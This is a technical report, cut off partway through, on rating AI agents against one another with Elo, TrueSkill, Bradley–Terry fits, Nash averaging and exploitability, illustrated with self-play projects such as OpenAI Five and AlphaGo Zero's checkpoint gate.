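# Elo, TrueSkill and Nash averaging as measures for selecting AI agents

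## How agents come to be selected by playing one another

Elo, TrueSkill and Nash averaging each turn the results of contests into one number per contestant. Arpad Elo devised his system for chess players. TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) later proposed Nash averaging for AI systems, so that near-identical opponents would no longer skew a ranking.

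AI developers apply these methods to *agents*, which are trained programs that play a game or perform a task. Two versions of one program count as two agents, and a version saved during training is a *checkpoint*. The *pool* is the set of agents whose results against one another determine the ratings. A rating based only on information from within the pool is a *relative rating*. Developers often use relative ratings to decide which agents to keep, copy or release.

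### Why developers rate agents against each other

When agents are selected by playing one another, the usual reason is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as training in which an agent plays copies or past versions of itself. Scores from self-play are a poor record of progress. In a symmetric game, an agent that plays its own current version wins about half the time throughout training, even as it improves. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) also notes that score plots may not show an agent's improvement, because its opponent gets stronger along with it.

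Researchers can't always test an agent against an outside opponent, either a person or a hand-written bot. Sometimes the agent has already surpassed everyone available. Balduzzi and colleagues remark that agents trained far beyond human level "can only really be evaluated against each other". Sometimes no outside opponent ever existed. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a two-a-side soccer game of their own design, with simulated physics. They had no human baseline or scripted bot, so they drew the opponents for evaluation from ten teams that earlier training runs had produced.

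*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI kept adding reference agents to its pool as the agent it was training "outgrew" the existing ones. The final pool held 83 agents, mostly versions from that agent's own training history. Their TrueSkill ratings ranged from 0 for random play to 254 for the version that beat the world champions.

Language models are now also evaluated by playing one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced a public arena for games between models in August 2025, explains that a benchmark stops separating models as their scores approach 100%. Opponents get harder to beat as they improve, so the arena ranks models by more than a hundred matches between every pair. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) uses competition in training, replacing absolute scores with matches against opponents that change as the model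 does.

Agents are sometimes still measured against an outside standard. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, put their strategy-game agent on a public ladder full of human players, where it came first in all ten weekly standings. But a two-month deployment is far too slow for comparing design choices. For those comparisons they used what they call local Elo, in which the checkpoints being compared play only each other. Each comparison has its own scale, so local Elo ratings from different comparisons can't be compared directly.

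Opponents that change can also be useful where a fixed one exists, because an agent can get very good at beating one bad bot. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, warn that candidates evaluated against static opponents may overfit to their opponents' quirks.

### What a rating can decide

Researchers can use a rating to choose which checkpoint to keep. To decide between the latest version of their network and a running average of its recent versions, Straka and colleagues had the two play 500 games at regular intervals. The average was ahead from early in training onwards, so they deployed it.

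Matches between agents can also determine which agent to copy. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag and periodically replaced weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones. This procedure is called population-based training.

Developers can also use ratings to choose training opponents. The same Capture the Flag project used Elo ratings to favour teammates and opponents of similar skill to each agent, so that the outcome of a game was uncertain enough to learn from.

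A misleading rating does different damage in each of these three decisions. Keeping the wrong checkpoint leaves a developer with one worse agent, while copying the wrong agent passes its faults to its descendants. A bad choice of opponents changes what every agent in the pool learns next, and so changes what later ratings measure. Li and colleagues make all three decisions in a single system, in which a language model rewrites game-playing programs. Past scores determine which program the model edits next. When progress against the current opponent levels off, the current champion plays a separate confirmation tournament. If it passes, the developers freeze it and use it as the opponent for the next round.

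### The win matrix

Behind every rating in this report stands a table of who beats whom. The *win matrix* gives, for each pair of agents, the probability that the row agent beats the column agent. Here is an invented pool of three:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **B** | 0.30 | – | 0.60 |
| **C** | 0.20 | 0.40 | – |

Each pair of mirrored entries adds up to 1 if a draw counts as half a win. Here A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, so the results are *transitive* and the order A, B, C describes them fairly. Rating the agents reduces the table to three numbers, which loses little information for a table like this one.

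In practice, the matrix entries are estimates. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains agents to play simulated badminton, estimates each entry from 200 rallies. The standard error for an even match is about 3.5 percentage points, so an entry of 0.53 is weak evidence that the row agent is better. The paper therefore relies on large, persistent gaps and treats small differences between neighbouring checkpoints as noise. It also notes that a checkpoint can do well against recent opponents and still be vulnerable to an older style of play. Averaging the entries in a row hides this kind of weakness.

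### Cycles and equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of results that no ranking can describe. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A set of agents like this, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, is a *cycle*. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, and score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0:

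| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. Every row adds up to zero, so all three agents have the same average and none of them is best.

A player need not commit to one move, though. A *mixed strategy* chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. Let an opponent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Against that opponent, rock earns $s - p$ on average, paper earns $r - s$, and scissors earns $p - r$. A player who picks each move a third of the time earns the average of those three amounts:

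$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r)\right]=0$$

The terms cancel for any $r$, $p$ and $s$, so no strategy can beat the uniform mixture on average. Any other mixture can be beaten. For example, someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 per game to an opponent who always plays paper.

When both players use the uniform mixture, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The uniform mixture never loses on average, but it never wins on average either, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

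The same reasoning applies to a pool of agents if we treat the choice of an agent as the move. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the equilibrium mixture as a stand-in for the best agent in games that have no best agent, because on average it beats or ties every agent in the pool. The equilibrium is A alone in the transitive table above, and a third of each move in rock-paper-scissors. But this guarantee holds only against agents in the pool. If scissors is removed, paper beats every other agent and the equilibrium is paper alone. The same paper points out that it is always possible that an agent that looks dominated belongs to a cycle that the pool only partly contains.

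Cycles also occur among trained agents. Liu and colleagues played a million matches among their ten soccer teams and reported that three of the teams were non-transitive. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. (These figures count draws together with wins, so they aren't entries of a win matrix.) In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that real games typically mix transitive and cyclic structure. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for transitive strength and width stands for the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. They found this shape in nine real games. If they are right, a higher rating usually carries some information about strength, but cycles make it less reliable, to a degree that varies with the game and the level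 of play.

### Relative and absolute fitness

*Fitness*, a term AI developers borrowed from biology, is the quantity a selection procedure uses to decide which agents survive or get copied. Fitness is relative when it comes only from results against the other agents. *Absolute* performance is scored on a measure that stays the same when the other agents change. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) makes the same distinction, calling the relative kind subjective and the absolute kind objective, and traces a family of failures to doubt about whether progress in one implies progress in the other.

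Training against one another need not make agents stronger, as an invented example shows. Each agent has a strength, and its chance of beating an opponent is its own strength divided by the sum of the two, which is the rule Elo's system assumes. Agents A, B and C start with strengths 8, 4 and 2, and a frozen reference bot outside the pool has strength 1. After A, B and C train further against one another, each has dropped to a quarter of its former strength.

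| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 67% | 67% |
| B beats C | 67% | 67% |
| A beats C | 80% | 80% |
| A beats the reference bot | 89% | 67% |
| B beats the reference bot | 80% | 50% |
| C beats the reference bot | 67% | 33% |

Every agent has become worse by the absolute measure, but the pool's win matrix hasn't changed, so neither has any rating computed from it. This could happen if, say, all three agents lost the ability to handle an opening that none of them plays any more, because the lapse would not lose them any games within the pool.

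Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, faced this problem with simulated predator and prey robots that evolved against each other. They note that flat fitness curves can mean that both populations have stagnated or that both are improving at the same pace, while a rising curve can mean that one population got better or that its rivals got worse. They distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past ones) and global progress (against all possible ones), and describe how local progress can occur without global progress. Predators adopt a tactic that works on the prey, the prey switch to a counter, and the predators switch in turn. The prey's original tactic then works again, and soon both populations are back where they began, even though each switch improved results against current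 opponents.

Relative selection can still produce progress by an absolute measure. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The evolved programs were then tested against human-written ones that had played no part in selecting them. A program evolved to beat a single opponent defeated only about 28% of the human-written programs. When each new program had to beat all its predecessors, a large and growing set of opponents, later programs did better against the human-written ones.

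A measure based on fixed opponents can still be narrow. For its published Dota results, OpenAI measured its agent against a constant set of 83 reference agents, but most of these were earlier versions of the same agent.

### Exploitability

Another way out of the pool is to ask how badly an agent can lose. Fix the agent's way of playing and look for the opponent that does best against it, its *best response*. *Exploitability* is how much that opponent can win. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, a strategy $\pi$ falls short by

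$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

where $v^*$ is what perfect play guarantees and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is what $\pi$ earns against its best response $b(\pi)$. The exploitability figure averages this shortfall over the players' seats. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has exploitability 1, and the uniform mixture has exploitability 0. Only an equilibrium strategy reaches zero.

Match results can be a bad guide to how much an agent would lose to a best response. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent at Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and had it play a strategy from a game-theoretic solver. The agent lost only 0.72 per game, but a best response could take 2.39 per game from it, averaged over the two seats. A player that picks its moves at random gives up 2.37, so by this measure the trained agent was no better than random play.

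Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree, and no-limit Texas hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points. Developers therefore train an opponent to approximate the best response. This gives only a lower bound on how much the agent can lose, since the trained opponent may miss weaknesses that a better one would exploit. Looking for the most damaging opponent already in the pool takes less computation but misses more. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the most damaging opponent within a population of bots achieved on average 75.2% of what a specially trained opponent did.

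Exploitability does not replace a rating either. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one particularly clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is obviously better at chess. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the agent.

### The question for a selector

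Balduzzi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that in games with cycles "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear". A developer who picks the top-rated agent is selecting for strength against the agents in that pool, usually without meaning to. The rest of this report is about what property an agent has *because* a developer chose it for outrating its rivals. That property could equally be general skill at the game, a good match-up against the most numerous opponents, or some way of making the others play worse. Each of these can put an agent at the top of the same win matrix.

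## Computing Elo and TrueSkill ratings from match results

The qualities that a top rating selects for depend partly on how the rating is calculated. Elo and TrueSkill both predict a game's result from the two agents' ratings, then adjust those ratings after the game, with larger changes for more surprising results. Elo keeps one number per agent, while TrueSkill keeps an estimate of the agent's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

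### Elo's prediction and update

If agents A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's *expected score* is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

This is A's chance of winning plus half its chance of drawing. Leaving draws aside, a lead of 400 points means that A should win ten games for every one it loses. After a game, A's rating changes to

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The constant $K$, called the K-factor, caps how far one game can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

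Suppose A has a rating of 1600 and B has 1400. The formula gives A an expected score of 0.76. With $K=32$, one game has these effects:

| Result for A | Calculation | Change in A's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 32 × (1 − 0.76) | +7.7 |
| Draw | 32 × (0.5 − 0.76) | −8.3 |
| Loss | 32 × (0 − 0.76) | −24.3 |

A loses about three times as many points for a loss as it gains for a win. If A does score 76% against B, its frequent small gains and rarer large losses cancel out, and its rating stays about the same. If A scores 85% instead, it gains an average of 2.9 points per game at first, and the gap widens until it reaches about 300 points, where the formula gives an expected score of 0.85.

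### What the update is fitting

Elo's rule looks like bookkeeping, but it is also a standard way of fitting a statistical model. Write $\hat p$ for A's expected score and $S$ for the actual result. The *logistic loss* measures how bad the prediction was:

$$\ell = -S\ln \hat p-(1-S)\ln(1-\hat p)$$

In the example above the loss is 0.27 if A wins and 1.43 if A loses. *Gradient descent* reduces a loss by moving each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. Here the parameter is A's rating, and the chain rule gives the slope:

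$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R_A}=\underbrace{\frac{\hat p-S}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}}_{\partial \ell/\partial \hat p}\times\underbrace{\alpha\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}_{\partial \hat p/\partial R_A}=\alpha(\hat p-S),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\ln 10}{400}$$

The factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ cancels, so a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta\alpha(S-\hat p)$ to the rating. This is Elo's update with $K=\eta\alpha$. Balduzzi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for simplicity and note that step sizes of 16 and 32 give the updates that Arpad Elo introduced.

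They also prove where this process comes to rest. If every pair of agents has played and the updates use the average result for each pair, the ratings stop moving exactly when

$$\sum_j \bar p_{ij}=\sum_j \hat p_{ij}\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

where $\bar p_{ij}$ is the share of games that $i$ has actually won against $j$ and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the share that the ratings predict. In other words, each agent's predicted total of wins has to match its actual total. The individual match-ups need not agree. The transitive pool in the previous section, in which A beat B 70% of the time, shows the difference. The ratings that satisfy the condition put A 231 points above C and B 77 points above C:

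| | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.700 | 0.709 |
| A beats C | 0.800 | 0.791 |
| B beats C | 0.600 | 0.609 |
| A's total | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| B's total | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| C's total | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The predicted totals are all correct, and each individual prediction is off by only about one percentage point, which hardly matters for this pool. But many different win matrices have the same totals and therefore the same ratings. When a pool contains cycles, individual predictions can be badly wrong, as a later section explains.

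When every pair of agents has played equally often, Elo ratings fitted this way put the agents in the same order as their average win rates and change only the spacing between them. The order is the same because a higher rating raises an agent's predicted score against every opponent, so the agent with the larger total must have the higher rating. When agents have faced different opponents, the order can also differ, because a win over a strong opponent counts for more in Elo than a win over a weak one.

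### Anchoring the scale

Elo's formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every agent's rating changes no predictions, so match results can't determine where the scale starts. Whoever computes the ratings has to fix that point, which is called *anchoring*. Balduzzi and colleagues make the ratings sum to zero. In the Capture the Flag project, Jaderberg and colleagues usually set one of the game's scripted bots, Bot 4, to 1000. For the pool above, the ratings 231, 77 and 0 carry the same information as 1000, 846 and 769. A rating of 1800 can't be interpreted without knowing which other agents were in the pool and what the anchor was.

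When both players have the same $K$, the winner gains as many Elo points as the loser loses, so the average rating of a closed pool stays the same whether its agents improve or get worse. To measure progress in Elo points, a developer needs some agents that stay fixed and keep playing the others.

### Order effects and the choice of K

The update handles games one at a time, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. For example, if agents A and B both start at 1500 with $K=32$, and A wins the first ten games and B wins the next ten, B finishes 130 points ahead. The formula then gives B a 68% chance of winning the next game, even though each agent has won ten. If the wins had alternated, the gap would have been only about 14 points.

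$K$ determines how much recent games count. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes it as an arbitrary constant that people usually set by hand. A larger $K$ corrects errors faster but makes the rating noisier. For an agent of constant strength that plays equally strong opponents with fixed ratings, $K=32$ halves an error in the agent's rating in about 15 games. But each result still moves the rating by about 16 points, so in the long run it fluctuates around the correct value with a standard deviation of about 53 points. With $K=16$, the error takes about 30 games to halve, and the standard deviation falls to about 37 points. A 50-point lead on a list of running Elo ratings may therefore be noise, no matter how many games the agents have played.

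The usual remedy is to fit all the games at once. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each agent a positive strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\beta_i}{\beta_i+\beta_j}$$

Setting $\beta=10^{R/400}$ turns this into Elo's formula, so the two make the same kind of prediction. What differs is the fitting. A Bradley–Terry fit searches for the strengths that make the whole record of games most probable:

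$$\max_{\beta}\ \sum_{k}\ln\frac{\beta_{w_k}}{\beta_{w_k}+\beta_{l_k}}$$

where $w_k$ and $l_k$ are the winner and loser of game $k$. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the two agents that won ten games each receive equal ratings. The fit has its own awkward case: an agent that has won every game has no finite rating, since a higher one always fits the record a little better. Developers can prevent this with a Bayesian version, which starts from a mild assumption that ratings are not extreme.

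The appropriate method depends on whether the agents are changing. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study that ranks language models, points out that a model with fixed weights performs the same way from one game to the next, so the order of its games shouldn't matter. The same holds for saved checkpoints, and I see no reason except convenience to update their Elo ratings after each game instead of fitting all the ratings together. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent still in training, because its older results describe an earlier version of it. Jaderberg and colleagues updated Elo scores from the training games while their agents were learning, but fitted all the ratings together for a given set of evaluation matches.

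Neither method by itself shows how reliable a rating is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common solution, the *bootstrap*. The developer draws games at random from the record, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original, and then recomputes the ratings. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of an agent's ratings serves as its confidence interval.

### How well the formula fits real results

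Elo's formula assumes that one number per player explains every result. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested this in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and human votes between language models. For most datasets, they split the games at random, estimated each player's rating from one part, and checked whether those ratings could improve a Bradley–Terry fit to the other part. If the model were true, the ratings would not help, but they did in every case. They rejected the model for all eight datasets, using a different version of the test for the language models.

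But a false model can still predict well. Tang and colleagues had several systems predict each game from the games before it and compared their average logistic loss. Always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.693, and lower is better. One rival to Elo dropped the assumption of a single scale and simply tracked a separate win rate for each pair of players:

| | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Separate rate for each pair |
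|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 |
| Language models | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

When players have few games, most pairs have never met, so there is almost no data for estimating a separate win rate for each pair. With thousands of games per player, estimating separate rates is no longer a disadvantage. The researchers conclude that Elo succeeds largely because data is sparse, which lets a simple model that is somewhat wrong beat a flexible one that takes too long to learn.

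Pools of trained agents often produce far more match data. The ten soccer teams in the previous section played a million matches among themselves. With that much data, a developer can estimate the win matrix directly, so the best argument for compressing it into one number per agent no longer applies. Tang and colleagues also caution that Elo can fail to produce a consistent order under arbitrary matchmaking, even when the underlying results are transitive.

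Draws cause a separate problem because Elo's formula counts a draw as half a win, whoever the players are. In correspondence chess, where players may consult chess programs, about 95% of games between the top-rated players are drawn, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025). A player 50 points ahead has an expected score of 0.57, so every draw slightly lowers that player's rating and brings the two ratings closer together. The ratings of elite players stagnated and no longer distinguished them well. In 2023 the sport's international federation replaced its Elo-based system with one that Glickman designed, in which the chance of a draw depends on how strong the players are. The ratings of trained agents could bunch together in the same way in any game where good play usually leads to a draw.

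### Rating the members of a team

Elo's formula covers one player against one. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. Let $\psi_i$ be agent $i$'s rating, and let $m_i$ be the number of copies of that agent on the blue team minus the number on the red team. Then

$$P(\text{blue beats red})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\sum_i \psi_i m_i/400}}$$

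Each match now gives evidence about up to four agents. If an agent's teams win more often than expected from the other players' ratings, the fit raises that agent's rating. For the evaluation matches, the researchers drew both teams at random from the agents under test, so each agent played with and against many others. Each person played too few games for a reliable individual rating, so the researchers pooled the human players into two groups, the strongest 20% and everyone else.

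To decide which of two agents was better, population-based training used the formula to estimate how a team of two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. The formula adds teammates' ratings, so the gap between the teams is twice the gap between the agents. An agent 100 points ahead of another would win 64% of games one against one, but the formula gives its two-copy team 76%. This figure is an extrapolation, because the matchmaker chose four different agents for each training game and two copies of one agent never played together during training. If an agent did well only because its teammates covered for a weakness, two copies of it might do much worse than the formula predicts.

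### TrueSkill

An Elo rating of 1600 looks the same whether it is based on five games or five thousand. Chess organisations therefore treat a rating as provisional until the player has completed a set number of games, such as 20. Mark Glickman's Glicko system attaches a variance to each rating. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, does the same and extends the idea to teams and to games with more than two sides. Microsoft, where the three worked, used the system to match players on Xbox Live.

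TrueSkill separates skill from performance. Player $i$ has a skill $s_i$ that nobody can observe directly. The system describes what it has learned about $s_i$ by a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. In each game the player produces a performance $p_i$, drawn from another Gaussian centred on $s_i$ with standard deviation $\beta$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with Bradley–Terry strengths.) The higher performance wins. If the skills were known exactly, player 1 would beat player 2 with probability

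$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2\,\beta}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. Arpad Elo's original system also assumed Gaussian performances. Most current versions use the logistic formula instead, because its supporters argue that it fits chess results better.

The update starts from the difference between the winner's performance and the loser's. Before the game, this difference has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_w-\mu_l$ and variance

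$$c^2=2\beta^2+\sigma_w^2+\sigma_l^2$$

The result rules out every value below zero, since the winner must have performed better. That leaves a *truncated Gaussian*, a bell curve with its left part cut off. TrueSkill needs a Gaussian again for the next game, so it substitutes one with the correct new mean and variance for each player. For two players and no draws, the whole procedure reduces to four lines. With $t=(\mu_w-\mu_l)/c$ and $\varphi$ for the height of the standard bell curve,

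$$v=\frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)},\qquad w=v(v+t)$$

$$\mu_w\leftarrow\mu_w+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v$$

$$\mu_l\leftarrow\mu_l-\frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,v$$

$$\sigma_i^2\leftarrow\sigma_i^2\left(1-\frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}\,w\right)\quad\text{for each player}$$

$v$ is large when the result is a surprise and small when the favourite wins. In Elo's terms, $v$ takes the place of $S-E$ and $\sigma^2/c$ takes the place of $K$, so each player has its own K-factor, which shrinks as results accumulate. Some published versions of these formulas contain errors. For example, *How does AI play football?* (Scott, Fujii and Onishi, 2021) has a plus sign in the loser's update, which would raise a player's rating for losing.

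### One game between two newcomers

On Xbox Live every player started with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, or about 8.33. The performance noise $\beta$ was half that, about 4.17. Suppose two newcomers play, with no draws possible. Then $c^2=173.6$ and $c=13.2$. The means are equal, so $t=0$, $v=0.798$ and $w=0.637$. The means change by

$$\frac{69.4}{13.2}\times 0.798\approx 4.2$$

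| | Mean before | Mean after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 25 | 29.2 | 8.33 | 7.19 |
| Loser | 25 | 20.8 | 8.33 | 7.19 |

Those 4.2 points are a share of the change in the expected performance difference. That difference was zero before the game and rises to 10.5 once the result rules out the negative half of the distribution. TrueSkill divides the 10.5 points among the possible explanations in proportion to their variances. It attributes 4.2 to the winner's skill being higher than estimated, 4.2 to the loser's skill being lower, and 2.1 to luck in that game.

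If the same two players meet again and the first winner wins, each mean moves by only 1.8 points, because the ratings already made that result likely. If the first loser wins, each mean moves by 5.7 points. The players then have one win each, but their means are 23.5 and 26.5, with the more recent winner ahead. TrueSkill therefore still has order effects, although it starts from a model in which order shouldn't matter as long as skills stay constant. These effects arise because TrueSkill approximates: after each game it keeps a separate Gaussian for each player and discards everything else the result implied about the two players jointly.

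Human players' skill changes over time, so Xbox Live also widened each player's skill distribution slightly between games. Without this, the standard deviations would keep shrinking until new results hardly changed the ratings.

### Draws, teams and finishing orders

To allow for draws, Herbrich and colleagues add a margin $\varepsilon$. A player wins if they outperform the opponent by more than $\varepsilon$, and any smaller difference is a draw. They set the margin from the share of games that end in draws. A draw counts as evidence that the two skills are close, so a draw between players with very different ratings leads to a large update.

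TrueSkill models a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, the same assumption Jaderberg and colleagues made. It treats a finishing order as a chain of comparisons in which each team outperformed the one ranked just below it. A game among eight individual players gives seven comparisons. Each comparison affects the players in the next, so the algorithm passes corrections up and down the chain until the estimates stop changing. Elo's formula can't use a finishing order directly, so to compare the two systems, the TrueSkill researchers split these games into imaginary two-player matches and averaged the resulting Elo updates.

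They made the comparison on thousands of games from the test release of Halo 2, a shooting game. The figures are the share of teams that each system placed in the wrong order before the game:

| | Elo | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Eight players, each alone | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| One against one | 33.2% | 32.4% |
| Four against four | 34.9% | 35.2% |
| Eight against eight | 39.5% | 38.2% |

These differences are small, but TrueSkill was much better at predicting which games would be close, which matters more for matching players than for choosing the best one. Its ratings also converged faster. Two of the highest-rated players in the eight-player games reached stable TrueSkill ratings after about ten games each, while their Elo ratings were still climbing slowly.

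TrueSkill's one worse result was in games of four against four. Herbrich and colleagues suggest this may be because most of those games were Capture the Flag, where adding up the members' performances may misrepresent how a team works. Jaderberg and colleagues later used the same kind of sum for agents playing a different Capture the Flag game. Their ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since their agents and teams were different, but the earlier result is a reason to check a team's predicted results against games it has actually played.

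### The conservative score

Xbox Live showed players $\mu-3\sigma$ instead of their mean, to keep anyone from topping a leaderboard after a few lucky games. A player's true skill should almost certainly exceed this low estimate. (The TrueSkill paper calls it the 1% quantile, but only about 0.1% of a Gaussian lies more than three standard deviations below its mean.) Newcomers start at $25-3\times 25/3=0$. After the single game worked out above, the winner's score is 7.6 and the loser's is −0.8.

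A score of this kind favors agents that have played more games. Two checkpoints can both have a mean of 30, but if one has a deviation of 1 and the other a deviation of 3, their scores are 27 and 21. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest score may just be keeping the one that has played more. The public ladder on which Straka and colleagues tested their Generals.io agent ranks players by the same formula, so a player's displayed rating there rises as they play more games, even if the estimated mean does not change.

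Giving every agent enough matches reduces this problem. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 language-model agents to play four games of strategy and deception. The competition used TrueSkill with the usual starting values. For the final stage, the organisers froze the submissions, reset every rating and required at least 30 matches per agent in three of the games and 50 in the fourth.

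### OpenAI Five's reference pool

OpenAI used TrueSkill to track its agent OpenAI Five as it trained on Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The researchers wanted to compare versions trained months apart, so they needed a fixed scale on which ratings wouldn't drift as the pool of agents changed. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how they built it.

They first had the reference agents, 83 of them in the final pool, play many games against one another, and computed TrueSkill ratings from the results. They then shifted the scale so that an agent acting at random had a rating of 0. On this scale, a hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs was rated about 105. After that, the reference ratings stayed constant.

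During training, a separate group of computers repeatedly downloaded the newest version of the agent and had it play the reference agents. After each game, the researchers updated only the new version's TrueSkill rating. Each version started with the final mean of the version tested before it. After 750 games, they recorded the version's rating and moved on to the newest version, which gave them a measurement about every two hours. They also set the between-game widening of the distributions to zero, which makes sense because a version does not change while it is being tested.

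They tried to use only reference agents within 10 points of the new version, because lopsided games give little information about ratings. Under Elo's formula, the information one game gives about a rating gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the favourite's chance of winning. A game with an 85% favourite gives about half as much information as an even game, and a game with a 99% favourite gives about 4% as much.

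OpenAI's paper equates a TrueSkill gap of 10 points with an 85% win rate for the stronger side, and a gap of 8.3 points with about 80%. The textbook one-on-one formula, with the noise setting that the paper reports, instead gives more than 95% for 10 points and about 92% for 8.3. The win rate for a TrueSkill gap in another project should therefore be calculated from that project's settings or, better, from its game results.

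The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, about 31 steps of 8.3 points above random play. If each step multiplied the odds of winning by four, this version would be favoured over random play by more than $10^{18}$ to 1, which no experiment could confirm. These odds come from linking many comparisons between agents with similar ratings and assuming that the gaps add up, an assumption that cycles among the agents would break. Equal rating gains also don't represent equal amounts of learning. OpenAI Five's rating rose quickly to 200 early in training, and the researchers suspect this is because bad opponents are easier to learn to beat consistently.

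The fixed scale still helped the researchers choose training settings within the project. They counted how many versions each experimental run needed before it first reached ratings such as 100 or 175. The runs had all played the same reference agents, so they did not need to play one another. *MINDGAMES* now lets developers rate new language-model agents in a similar way, against a frozen set of highly ranked competition entries with a fixed schedule of games.

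### When the game changes

The game changed even though the reference agents were frozen. Dota 2's publisher released new versions during the ten months of training, and OpenAI added playable heroes and gave the agent new actions. Two agents must play on the same version of the game, and OpenAI used the newest. It updated the old agents' code to run on that version, but only the newer agents had trained on it. The paper acknowledges that this inflated the newer agents' ratings.

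The published graph of OpenAI Five's progress contains this bias. The researchers rated every version of the agent on the final version of the game, which puts the early ones at a disadvantage because some of the rules were unfamiliar to them. The curve bends upward at about the point where the researchers installed a major game update and let the agent control an action called buyback, and they believe part of this apparent improvement comes from the bias.

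Developers who still have the old version of the game can roughly gauge the effect by playing the same two agents on both versions. The newer agent has the advantage on the new version, and the older agent probably has it on the old one. If the newer agent wins about as often on both, the change in the game explains little of its lead. If its lead disappears on the old version, the rating mostly reflects which agent trained on the current rules.

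## Using ratings to decide which checkpoints to keep and copy

An agent's newest checkpoint may be weaker than an earlier one. In self-play, a weak checkpoint also produces poor training games for its successors. Developers can guard against this with *gating*, where a new checkpoint replaces the current one only after beating it in a match.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from games against itself, had a gate in its training loop:

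1. The best checkpoint so far plays 25,000 games against itself.
2. Meanwhile, the training process keeps adjusting the newest network, using positions from the latest 500,000 games. It saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.
3. Each new checkpoint plays 400 games against the best one.
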